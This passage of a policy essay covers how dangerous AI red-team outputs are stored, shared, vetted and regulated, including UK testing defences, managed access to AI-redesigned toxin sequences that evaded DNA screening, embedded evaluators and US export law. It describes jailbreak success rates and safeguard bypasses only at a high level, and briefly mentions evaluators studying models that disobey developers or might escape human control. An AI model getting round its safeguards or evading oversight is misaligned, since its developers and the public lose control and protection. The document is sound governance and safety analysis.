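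Testers therefore use substitutes. They can check separately whether a model will make sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, then infer what it might do with both abilities. This is lawful, but it can't measure how often the model would produce the illegal material.

The British government decided to authorize direct testing instead. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution for images they made during a test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Under the plan the government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorized testers, and regulations can then give them a defense to specified offences. The scheme can cover dangerous text as well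 as pictures. Hanson explained in a letter to another peer that it had grown to include extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and models that give advice on grooming.

Hanson said authorization would carry rigorous conditions. The government also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and look after the researchers who have to see the material. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the plan didn't go far enough.

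The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and only some of its provisions took effect on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The testing defense doesn't protect any tester until regulations are in place and ministers have then authorized that tester.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate such images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes the target as AI models optimized for the purpose. In the official text of the Act as it stood in August, this offence still had no start date. A person who received such a tool without asking for it has a defense if they "did not keep it for an unreasonable time". For automated testing, a time limit like this would make more sense than the American limit of two images, since testers can control how fast they delete files much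 better than how many a model produces.

### A license for weapons testing

Governments could offer developers a similar license to test models for weapons knowledge. It would name the organization, the hazards it could test for and the systems on which it could store the results. It would also set a maximum time for keeping each output, forbid training on the outputs without permission, and name an agency to call if an output looked real. The license would protect the holder from prosecution for creating and storing the material. For nuclear outputs, this would provide the good-faith protection that the Atomic Energy Act's main offence lacks.

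The comparison with abuse images weakens when someone has to decide what the license covers. A reviewer can usually recognize an illegal image by looking at it, but even a specialist may be unable to judge a new toxin design. Software can also recognize exact copies of known images by their hashes, but rewording a plan changes its hash without making the plan any less effective.

Abuse images and weapon plans also do harm differently. An abuse image can violate a real child whose likeness it uses, even if its maker never shows it to anyone. A weapon plan harms nobody until somebody acts on it, and until then it may help people working on vaccines, antidotes or detectors. A law requiring prompt destruction of both would serve the child but could deprive those people of useful information.

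The biggest difficulty with a testing license is that, in most fields, simply possessing a weapon plan is not an offence in the United States. Congress would have to make it one before anybody needed the exemption that the license provides. A law that covered everything about weapons would catch novelists and chemistry teachers, but if it covered only text that gave real uplift, people would often be unable to tell whether they were breaking it.

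Britain is closer to having such an offence. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A developer's safety work might well count as a reasonable excuse, but testers would be relying on a jury to agree. Advance authorization would therefore be more useful to British testers than to American ones.

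For US developers, a promise of expert help and legal certainty in nuclear testing seems more realistic than a general weapons license, because nuclear information already has a legal definition, though a broad one, and the government has an agency that can judge it.

### What deletion achieves

Fabio Urbina and his colleagues had no license and no rules to follow when their software generated a list of toxic molecules. They wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Anybody with the same tools could have recreated the list by the next morning. The article doesn't say whether they erased it.

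Deleting the list would still have helped, because a thief who found it wouldn't have needed the software, the skill to change the software or the idea of trying. Deletion, like a hold, is most useful for files that contain an expert's judgment and least useful when anyone can get the model and the prompt.

The model that produced an output can outlast it, even after the model is retired. In November 2025 Anthropic committed, for reasons unconnected with red-teaming, to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Destroying a file of outputs may also leave part of it in the weights of any model trained on it, since researchers have repeatedly extracted passages of training text from language models.

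Deletion is also irreversible, so it should wait until after review and any legal hold. The British Act includes a similar safeguard in another setting. Courts can order certain offenders to delete images, with up to five years in prison for failing to comply, but an offender doesn't have to delete them while an appeal is still possible.

Nobody can fully certify a deletion, because that would mean proving that no copy exists anywhere. Regulators usually accept a sworn statement instead. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The company had to confirm the deletions under penalty of perjury. That penalty gives executives a strong reason to be careful, but the statement depends on what they know.

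An outside auditor could check that the outputs are gone by watching the developer destroy the encryption keys and then searching the access log for earlier copies. The auditor would have to be independent. A New York State Senate bill on outside verifiers would bar verifiers and the developers they examine from holding financial stakes in each other, and would require developers to keep the verifiers' reports for at least five years. Such a report could record who had opened the files, when they were last copied and who destroyed the keys, without repeating the files' contents. If the developer never kept an access log, the auditor could confirm only that one copy is gone.

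## Who may see the outputs

Someone has to decide who may open a dangerous file, since an access log only shows who opened it. Giving more people access adds people who might fix the problem, but it also creates more copies that could be stolen. If each of 50 organizations had a 1 percent chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent.

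A developer can give someone a score, a written summary, a transcript with the dangerous passages removed, or the full output, depending on what that person needs for their job.

| Recipient | What they want it for | Least that usually works | When they need more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Repairing and retesting the model | Scores | They are fixing that particular weakness |
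| Outside evaluators | Checking the developer's claims | A random sample of full outputs, read on the developer's premises | The sample suggests that the scores are wrong |
| Rival developers | Finding the same weakness in their own models | The prompt, or a description of the attack | They can't reproduce the problem |
| Governments | Judging a threat, regulating, making law | A summary | Weapons experts have to decide whether a design is real |
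| Affected industries | Repairing a product or a defense | The part that concerns their product | They have to test the repair |
| Academics | Checking and extending the research | Methods in outline and redacted transcripts | The withheld part is what they study |
| The public | Deciding whether to trust the developer | Failure rates and the general type of threat | People have to act to protect themselves |

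Restricting access inside a company is probably the easiest step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, handles several developers' secrets and sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name (METR, 2026). A developer could treat its worst red-team outputs the same way. Export law may also require it to exclude some employees, since showing a technical file to a foreign colleague can count as a deemed export.

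Deciding what governments may see is harder because people in government do different jobs. A legislator can often work from a summary, but a weapons expert usually needs the full output, because the summary's writer may not have known which detail mattered. The CDC's long wait for the botulinum microbe shows what can go wrong when the people best able to judge a danger don't receive the material itself.

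### Managed access to redesigned proteins

Managed access means releasing dangerous material only to vetted people, under set conditions. The most complete example comes from a study of the software that screens DNA orders.

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders so that nobody can simply buy the gene for a known toxin. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to write alternative genetic codes for one toxin and sent them to four DNA companies. Virtually all of the codes passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At a workshop that October, the National Security Council's head of biosecurity told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

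*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), the full study, appeared in *Science* two years later. The team used openly available design software to create more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and the screening missed thousands of them. The team then worked with four companies on software patches and repeated the test. According to GlobalSpec, the patched tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences.

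That percentage covers only the variants more likely to keep working like the natural protein, according to the team's own summary, *The Paraphrase Project*. A computer predicted which variants those were, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3 percent would be harmful. The patches also help only when an order goes to a company that screens, and some companies don't. The same group returned to the subject in July 2026 in Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues' *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*.

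The screening companies needed the sequences because programmers can't repair a filter without seeing what it missed. They received the sequences well before *Science* published the study, and the patches were already in use by then. This was coordinated disclosure applied to biology, and it worked because a small number of companies could fix the problem. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, describes the process.

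The published paper gives the main result, the detection rates and an outline of the approach. The researchers withheld the sequences and some of the code, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. According to Microsoft, IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organization would take over the data if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the costs.

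Paul Keim suggested having a neutral third party handle the botulinum sequence, which would have spared other specialists from asking a competing laboratory for the data.

However, IBBIS is less neutral than it looks. One of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the study, and Microsoft, which employs the lead author, pays for the vetting. Nobody has suggested that this affected a decision, and anyone who understood the data well enough to guard it was likely to have worked on it. But a researcher who wanted the sequences to show that the study was wrong might reasonably want someone else to judge the request.

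IBBIS also has little control over what happens after it approves someone. A secrecy agreement can deter a careless professor, but IBBIS can enforce it only if it finds out about a breach. The safer method, which Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for the most dangerous pathogen data, keeps the data in one place and lets researchers send their code to it.

For AI developers, the main difficulty is volume. The protein study produced one large collection of similar files, so a single set of access terms could cover them all. A developer's red-teaming can produce a new and more varied collection every night. An outside body could perhaps vet people once, clear them for a class of outputs such as toxins, and leave the developer to decide which files belong to that class.

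### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sees only scores has to trust whoever produced them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need the same access as employees. It says some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testing a model reveals little about those procedures.

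In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators are there mainly to study whether models disobey their developers, not to read weapon plans, but their contracts are the best available guide to what someone who has seen a developer's private files may tell others.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. In October it gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides for itself whether a passage falls into one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access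 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

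The redactions didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report. Readers with only the public version can see the disagreement but can't easily tell who is right.

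OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

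Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the redaction of any non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because a model can do harm inside a company before the public hears of it.

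Transluce also negotiated some useful protections. It can tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will receive the evidence.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm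 something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

A contract for hazardous outputs should copy the ban on redacting findings merely because they are unfavorable. It could also allow the evaluator to publish, for every redaction, whether the company made it because the passage was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable. Readers could then judge how much of the secrecy was for safety.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the evidence itself should be public. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, she says, so the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Her argument is persuasive for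 test designs and failure rates but weaker for weapon designs, where the evidence that an output is dangerous is often the dangerous passage itself, and access may have to be limited to a few qualified readers.

Each evaluator is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. Evaluators can avoid creating a second archive for thieves to target by reading the worst files only on the developer's own machines.

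### What developers tell their rivals

To check whether its model has the same weakness as a competitor's, a developer needs the prompt. It doesn't need the weapon plan that the competitor's model produced, because it can generate its own answer. Rivals can therefore often leave out the most dangerous text when they share findings, although the prompt is still hazardous until everyone has repaired their models.

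In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to make it easier to share information through the Forum. The agreement covers weaknesses such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse a model, and capabilities that could endanger public safety or national security. Under the Forum's later reporting tiers for biology, specific weaknesses would stay in closed channels like the Forum's.

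Competitors have reasons to share little. A company that reports a weakness in its own model helps its rivals win customers, and it benefits only if the others report theirs. But rivals can still cooperate. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed and published what they found.

The Forum's membership is a bigger limitation, because the same attack often works on several companies' models, including those of developers who have not signed the agreement. An early warning helps makers of open-weight models least, because they can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A member might also hesitate to send a working attack to a company in a rival country. It could send a general description first, and the prompt only if the recipient showed it could fix the problem.

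### What red-team papers leave out

In 2022 Anthropic published almost 39,000 conversations in which people had tried to make its models misbehave. That was reasonable when models knew too little to be much help to an attacker. Researchers who test models for weapons knowledge now tend to publish less.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) shows what a paper on dangerous AI outputs might publish and what it might withhold. Researchers at the AI security firm Enkrypt AI sent 1,140 requests to each of ten leading models, and two people classified every answer as safe or unsafe. Between 2 and 96 percent of the requests succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of attack. The researchers notified the affected developers before publication. They published success rates for each model, kind of attack and class of weapon, but did not release the full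 set of prompts or the code for disguising them.

Publishing only a table of success rates hides the exact wording but may still help an attacker by showing which model to try first, which is another example of Bostrom's attention hazard. The table also lets customers and regulators see which developers have neglected their safeguards, and it would put no pressure on those developers if it left out their names. Naming them seems right once they have had time to respond.

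Withholding the prompts makes the study harder to check. Kumar and colleagues describe their methods as transparent enough to keep the study reproducible, but nobody can rerun it exactly without the prompts. Readers also can't check whether the answers marked "unsafe" would have given anyone real uplift, which the study did not measure. Enkrypt AI sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results. The numbers may still be right, but this interest makes an independent check more valuable.

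Only a few people would need to see the answers to check how many are actually dangerous. A government institute or another trusted reader could examine 100 answers chosen at random and estimate the dangerous share to within about ten percentage points. The paper could then publish that estimate and keep the answers private.

### Secrecy that protects the wrong thing

In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. The participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems produce misinformation, leak personal data or otherwise misbehave. NIST wrote a report on the exercise but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* in 2025 that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump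 administration.

If those anonymous sources are right, the decision not to publish had little to do with hazard. Some of the 139 findings may have described usable attacks, but NIST could have told the makers of the systems, waited for repairs and then published. Participants had also found parts of NIST's own guidance on AI risk too vague to apply. Publishing that criticism could have helped other testers and would have posed little danger.

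President Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification bars US officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It does not cover agencies that simply leave a report unpublished, nor does it cover private companies.

Companies can have mixed motives as well. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She wrote that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that omitting it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that arguments against publishing the report did not apply to showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December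 11.

Byrne has the better argument on principle, since withholding something from rivals doesn't require withholding it from legislators. Anthropic has a practical worry, because parliamentary committees can publish the evidence they receive, and the company would have to trust this one not to. A few members could read the report in a secure room and leave without a copy. The same procedure would have worked if the report had contained a weapon design, although most members wouldn't have needed to see the design.

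### Who should do the vetting

Developers know their outputs best, but if every reader needs a developer's approval, the developer chooses its own critics. Transluce staff already need OpenAI's approval to work in its offices. The agreed grounds for that decision are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and a short list like this at least gives a rejected candidate specific grounds to dispute.

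Governments can run background checks on applicants, and only they have the experts to assess nuclear outputs. But an agency may favor its own citizens, and it may want to use what it sees, as the NSA has with cryptographic flaws. For biology and chemistry, an independent body like IBBIS seems a better default, provided it has several funders, its reviewers take no part in decisions about their own research, and applicants get an answer by a deadline and can appeal.

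Whoever does the vetting shouldn't rely too heavily on credentials. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That scientist would have passed almost any check of affiliation and expertise.

Credential checks also work badly for people far from the main laboratories. A reviewer in Geneva can confirm a Stanford professor's identity in minutes, but may never have heard of a provincial hospital in Indonesia whose virologist has an equally good reason to see the outputs. Secure computers and legal advice cost money too. If reviewers treat an unfamiliar institution as a risk, the countries where an outbreak is most likely to start may be the last to receive the information.

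Excluded countries can retaliate. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to World Health Organization laboratories around the start of 2007, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a system for sharing both the viruses and the benefits. A managed-access scheme for AI outputs could avoid some of this resentment by recruiting reviewers from many regions, paying for remote access to a secure system, and publishing how many requests it refuses from each country.

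Small laboratories face similar obstacles even in rich countries. Researchers whom every reviewer turns away can still ask an open-weight model the same questions on their own computers, and then nobody checks who they are or how they store the answers.

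## Who has legal power over privately generated outputs

A vetting committee can refuse to hand over its own copy of a dangerous file, but it can't order the developer to lock up, withhold or destroy the original. No single US official has the power to give that order for every kind of hazard. Several laws each cover part of the material and start to apply at different moments.

| Source of authority | What it covers | When it begins | Who uses it | What it can require |
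|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive-order classification | Information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | When an authorized official classifies it | Federal agencies | Secure storage, limits on sharing and approved methods of destruction |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and materials, on the government's reading whoever the author is | At creation | Department of Energy, prosecutors and courts | Mainly limits on sharing |
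| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | When the patent office issues an order | The patent office, at a defense agency's request | Secrecy, renewable every year |
| Export controls | Technical information tied to listed weapons, materials or equipment | When somebody sends it abroad or shows it to a foreign national | Commerce and State Departments | A license before sharing, and records for five years |
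| Executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | When a developer volunteers | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Nothing compulsory |
| State AI laws | Large developers' safety policies and serious incidents | When a developer or model meets the law's thresholds | Mainly state attorneys general | Publication, reports and some record-keeping |
| Contracts | Whatever the parties agree | On signature, so they can cover outputs from creation | The parties | Storage, limits on sharing and destruction |
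| Informal requests | Whatever worries officials | When officials learn of the material | Any official | Nothing, formally |

### When an output becomes government information

Under the president's executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or commissioned it, according to Secrecy News. This excludes most of what a developer's red team produces. A company that pays for its own tests owns the results, so officials cannot classify them under the order, however dangerous they are.

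Testing agreements complicate the question of who has legal power over privately generated outputs. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

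If a government tester types the prompt on a government computer, the government has produced the output, and an official can classify it. If an agency hires the developer to run the test, the developer has probably produced the output for the government. But if a developer runs its own test and sends CAISI a copy, the developer's original seems to stay unclassified. The executive order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, and an agency that receives a copy did not originate the output. NIST's announcement includes no terms on who owns the transcripts, so a developer would be wise to settle ownership before testing starts.

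The same text can therefore be classified or unclassified depending on where it was produced. If a tester in a classified room gets an attack plan from a model, and the developer's own software gets an identical plan overnight, only the tester's copy is classified. A cleared engineer who has read both can't tell uncleared colleagues that the overnight plan matches the one that alarmed the government, even if those colleagues are deciding how carefully to store it.

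The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the NSA used against academic cryptographers in 1978, covers private ideas only once somebody applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year at a time. The inventor can claim compensation but faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention.

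Hardly any red-team output will appear in a patent application, where a secrecy order could cover it. Nobody patents an attack plan, and US patent law requires a human inventor. A new toxin might qualify for a patent if a person had contributed enough to its design, but the developer could avoid a secrecy order by not applying.

Secrecy News wrote in 2001 that this law and the Atomic Energy Act were the only ones under which the government asserted national security controls on private information. That overlooks export law, which can stop a private author from sharing information with foreigners, even though it doesn't make the information secret from everybody. This can affect AI laboratories because they employ many foreigners.

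### Why export rules cover machine-written text

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under ITAR, "technical data" means information required to design, make or operate a listed military item. The EAR's equivalent, "technology", means information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item.

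Neither definition mentions an author. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* defends that omission, arguing that a missile guidance schematic is equally useful to a foreign army whether a chatbot or an engineer produces it.

The definitions are narrower than they sound. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that under the main international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, information is covered only if it is needed to give a listed item the performance that governments want to control. A plan to sabotage a water plant with ordinary tools probably involves no listed item. Separate catch-all rules cover unlisted technology, but only for certain destinations and uses, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs. A weapon design that would never work is arguably not required to make anything, but it could still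 be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act.

The Law Reform Institute, which studies AI policy and export law, tested whether public models already produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who used to decide for the State Department which items ITAR covers. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled in at least one category.

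As Just Security acknowledges, the test proves only that plain questions can produce controlled material. The testers did not measure how often this happens, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. Accuracy matters legally as well as practically if wrong answers fall outside the definition of controlled material. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a roadmap, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Still, a red team that tries to defeat safeguards should expect more controlled material than the plain questions produced.

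The exclusions for public information will often protect developers, since models learn largely from public text, but Just Security gives three reasons why they can fail. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains. ITAR's exclusion covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research that scientists ordinarily publish. And an answer to one user isn't a publication, even if anybody can use the model. The first reason resembles the government's compilation argument against *The Progressive*, but here regulators don't have to satisfy the test for a prior restraint before they require a license.

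The EAR's exclusion is broader. Information on a website open to everyone generally counts as published so, oddly, a developer may need a license to email a controlled file to one colleague in Brazil but not to post the same file publicly. Knezo found a similar incentive to publish in the exemption for fundamental research.

### Who the exporter is

Liability for an unlicensed export falls on the exporter. When a user in China asks an American model for radar specifications, the user is the recipient. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, at least when the company keeps the weights private, because only that company can screen users or filter answers.

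Civil penalties don't depend on fault, so a developer may still be liable when a user tricks its model. The same would apply to outside testers. If a developer pays a researcher in Germany to attack its model, and the model gives the researcher a controlled design, the developer has probably exported that design.

Deliberate ignorance is a poor defense under export rules on forbidden end uses. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* explains that the law treats exporters who avoid learning how a customer will use an item as if they had known. These rules concern the customer's plans, not the contents of an unread file. Even so, a developer gains less by choosing not to look than it might under the Atomic Energy Act, where the main offense depends on what the developer had reason to believe.

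### Deemed exports inside the laboratory

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule doesn't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70 percent. Some of those people have become citizens or permanent residents, so the rule affects a smaller share.

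Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites 2016 statements by BIS that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily one either. A Canadian engineer who is able to open the red-team folder has therefore received nothing until she opens it, but if she then studies a controlled design, her employer may have exported that design to Canada. Access logs matter for export law as well as security because they can show whether she opened the folder.

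The rule doesn't apply at creation, so software can generate and grade outputs on a server in California without exporting anything. But the developer then has to decide who may read them, and an expert can take hours to determine whether a single document is controlled. Doing this for 100,000 outputs is impractical, so the cautious course is to treat the whole log as controlled and keep foreign staff from reading it. This amounts to a provisional hold from creation, except that it depends on the reader's nationality instead of the danger of the output, and no review is scheduled that could lift it.

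Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. These plans combine logging, staff screening, training and audits. They let organizations employ foreign researchers without showing them everything, but they don't identify which outputs are controlled.

### Delays in biosecurity testing

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe how these controls affect tests for biological weapons knowledge. Many of the best evaluators are from Britain, Canada or the European Union. One round of testing can involve several possible exports, because a foreign expert might write the prompts, read the answers or help repair the safeguards. An export license can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their evaluations within weeks. A laboratory can delay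 its product, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

The problem is worse under ITAR than under the EAR. For certain biological technology, the EAR requires no license for exports to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. That covers much of what a British or Canadian evaluator would see. ITAR has exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but they exclude information about biological agents. Both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, so the wait should be longest for new evaluators and unexpected findings.

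Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify any evaluation that a license delayed. The best evidence that the problem is real comes from OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization. OpenAI would benefit from looser rules, but a company that wanted to skip testing would have little reason to ask for permission to test.

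American testers also worry about the Export Administration Regulations, which forbid US persons to provide any service, anywhere, that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this shouldn't apply to a tester who gets a model to describe such work in order to prevent it, and they are surely right about the rule's purpose. They want the Bureau of Industry and Security to confirm that such testing is allowed, since researchers shouldn't have to risk prison by relying on a law professor's interpretation. They also propose an exemption for approved organizations that screen their staff, accept audits and keep their evaluation records for the government. Keeping those records would make it harder to destroy hazardous outputs early.

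They add that export law can also be useful, because a developer that could be liable for exporting pathogen data to its users has good reason to find out whether its model will supply any.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to whole models, after a company showed officials a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. On June 12 the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere from accessing Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

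A red-team finding had prompted the order, and the two sides disagreed about how much uplift the finding gave. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find. An article in War on the Rocks argued that, even if the government was right, the government had no trusted, standard process for checking the claim. This criticism seems fair, because nobody outside the dispute examined the outputs and published a conclusion.

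The legal basis was also weak. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. A person who sends Fable a question doesn't receive the model's weights or code.

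Rozenshtein suggests a better theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves "technology" because they contain information necessary for developing controlled items. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter named the models and not particular answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet amount only to potential access. Neither reply helps a developer who has stored red-team outputs, because those files already exist and giving one to a foreign colleague is plainly a release. Export law can therefore reach stored outputs more easily than the models that generated them.

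On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the requirement a week earlier. The withdrawal restored access but did not settle whether the department had the power it claimed. Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

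The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since written a general rule on remote access, but it applies to chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, restricts exports to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from countries of concern. It also formally rescinds a Biden-era rule that would have controlled model weights.

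### The June order and the memorandum that followed

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate repairs.

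The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval for publishing a model, and it gives no one power over a developer's test outputs. The government can classify its own benchmark, threshold and results, so a developer could be unaware of how the NSA had scored its model even if it owned every transcript the model had produced. Under the order, officials share those assessments "as appropriate".

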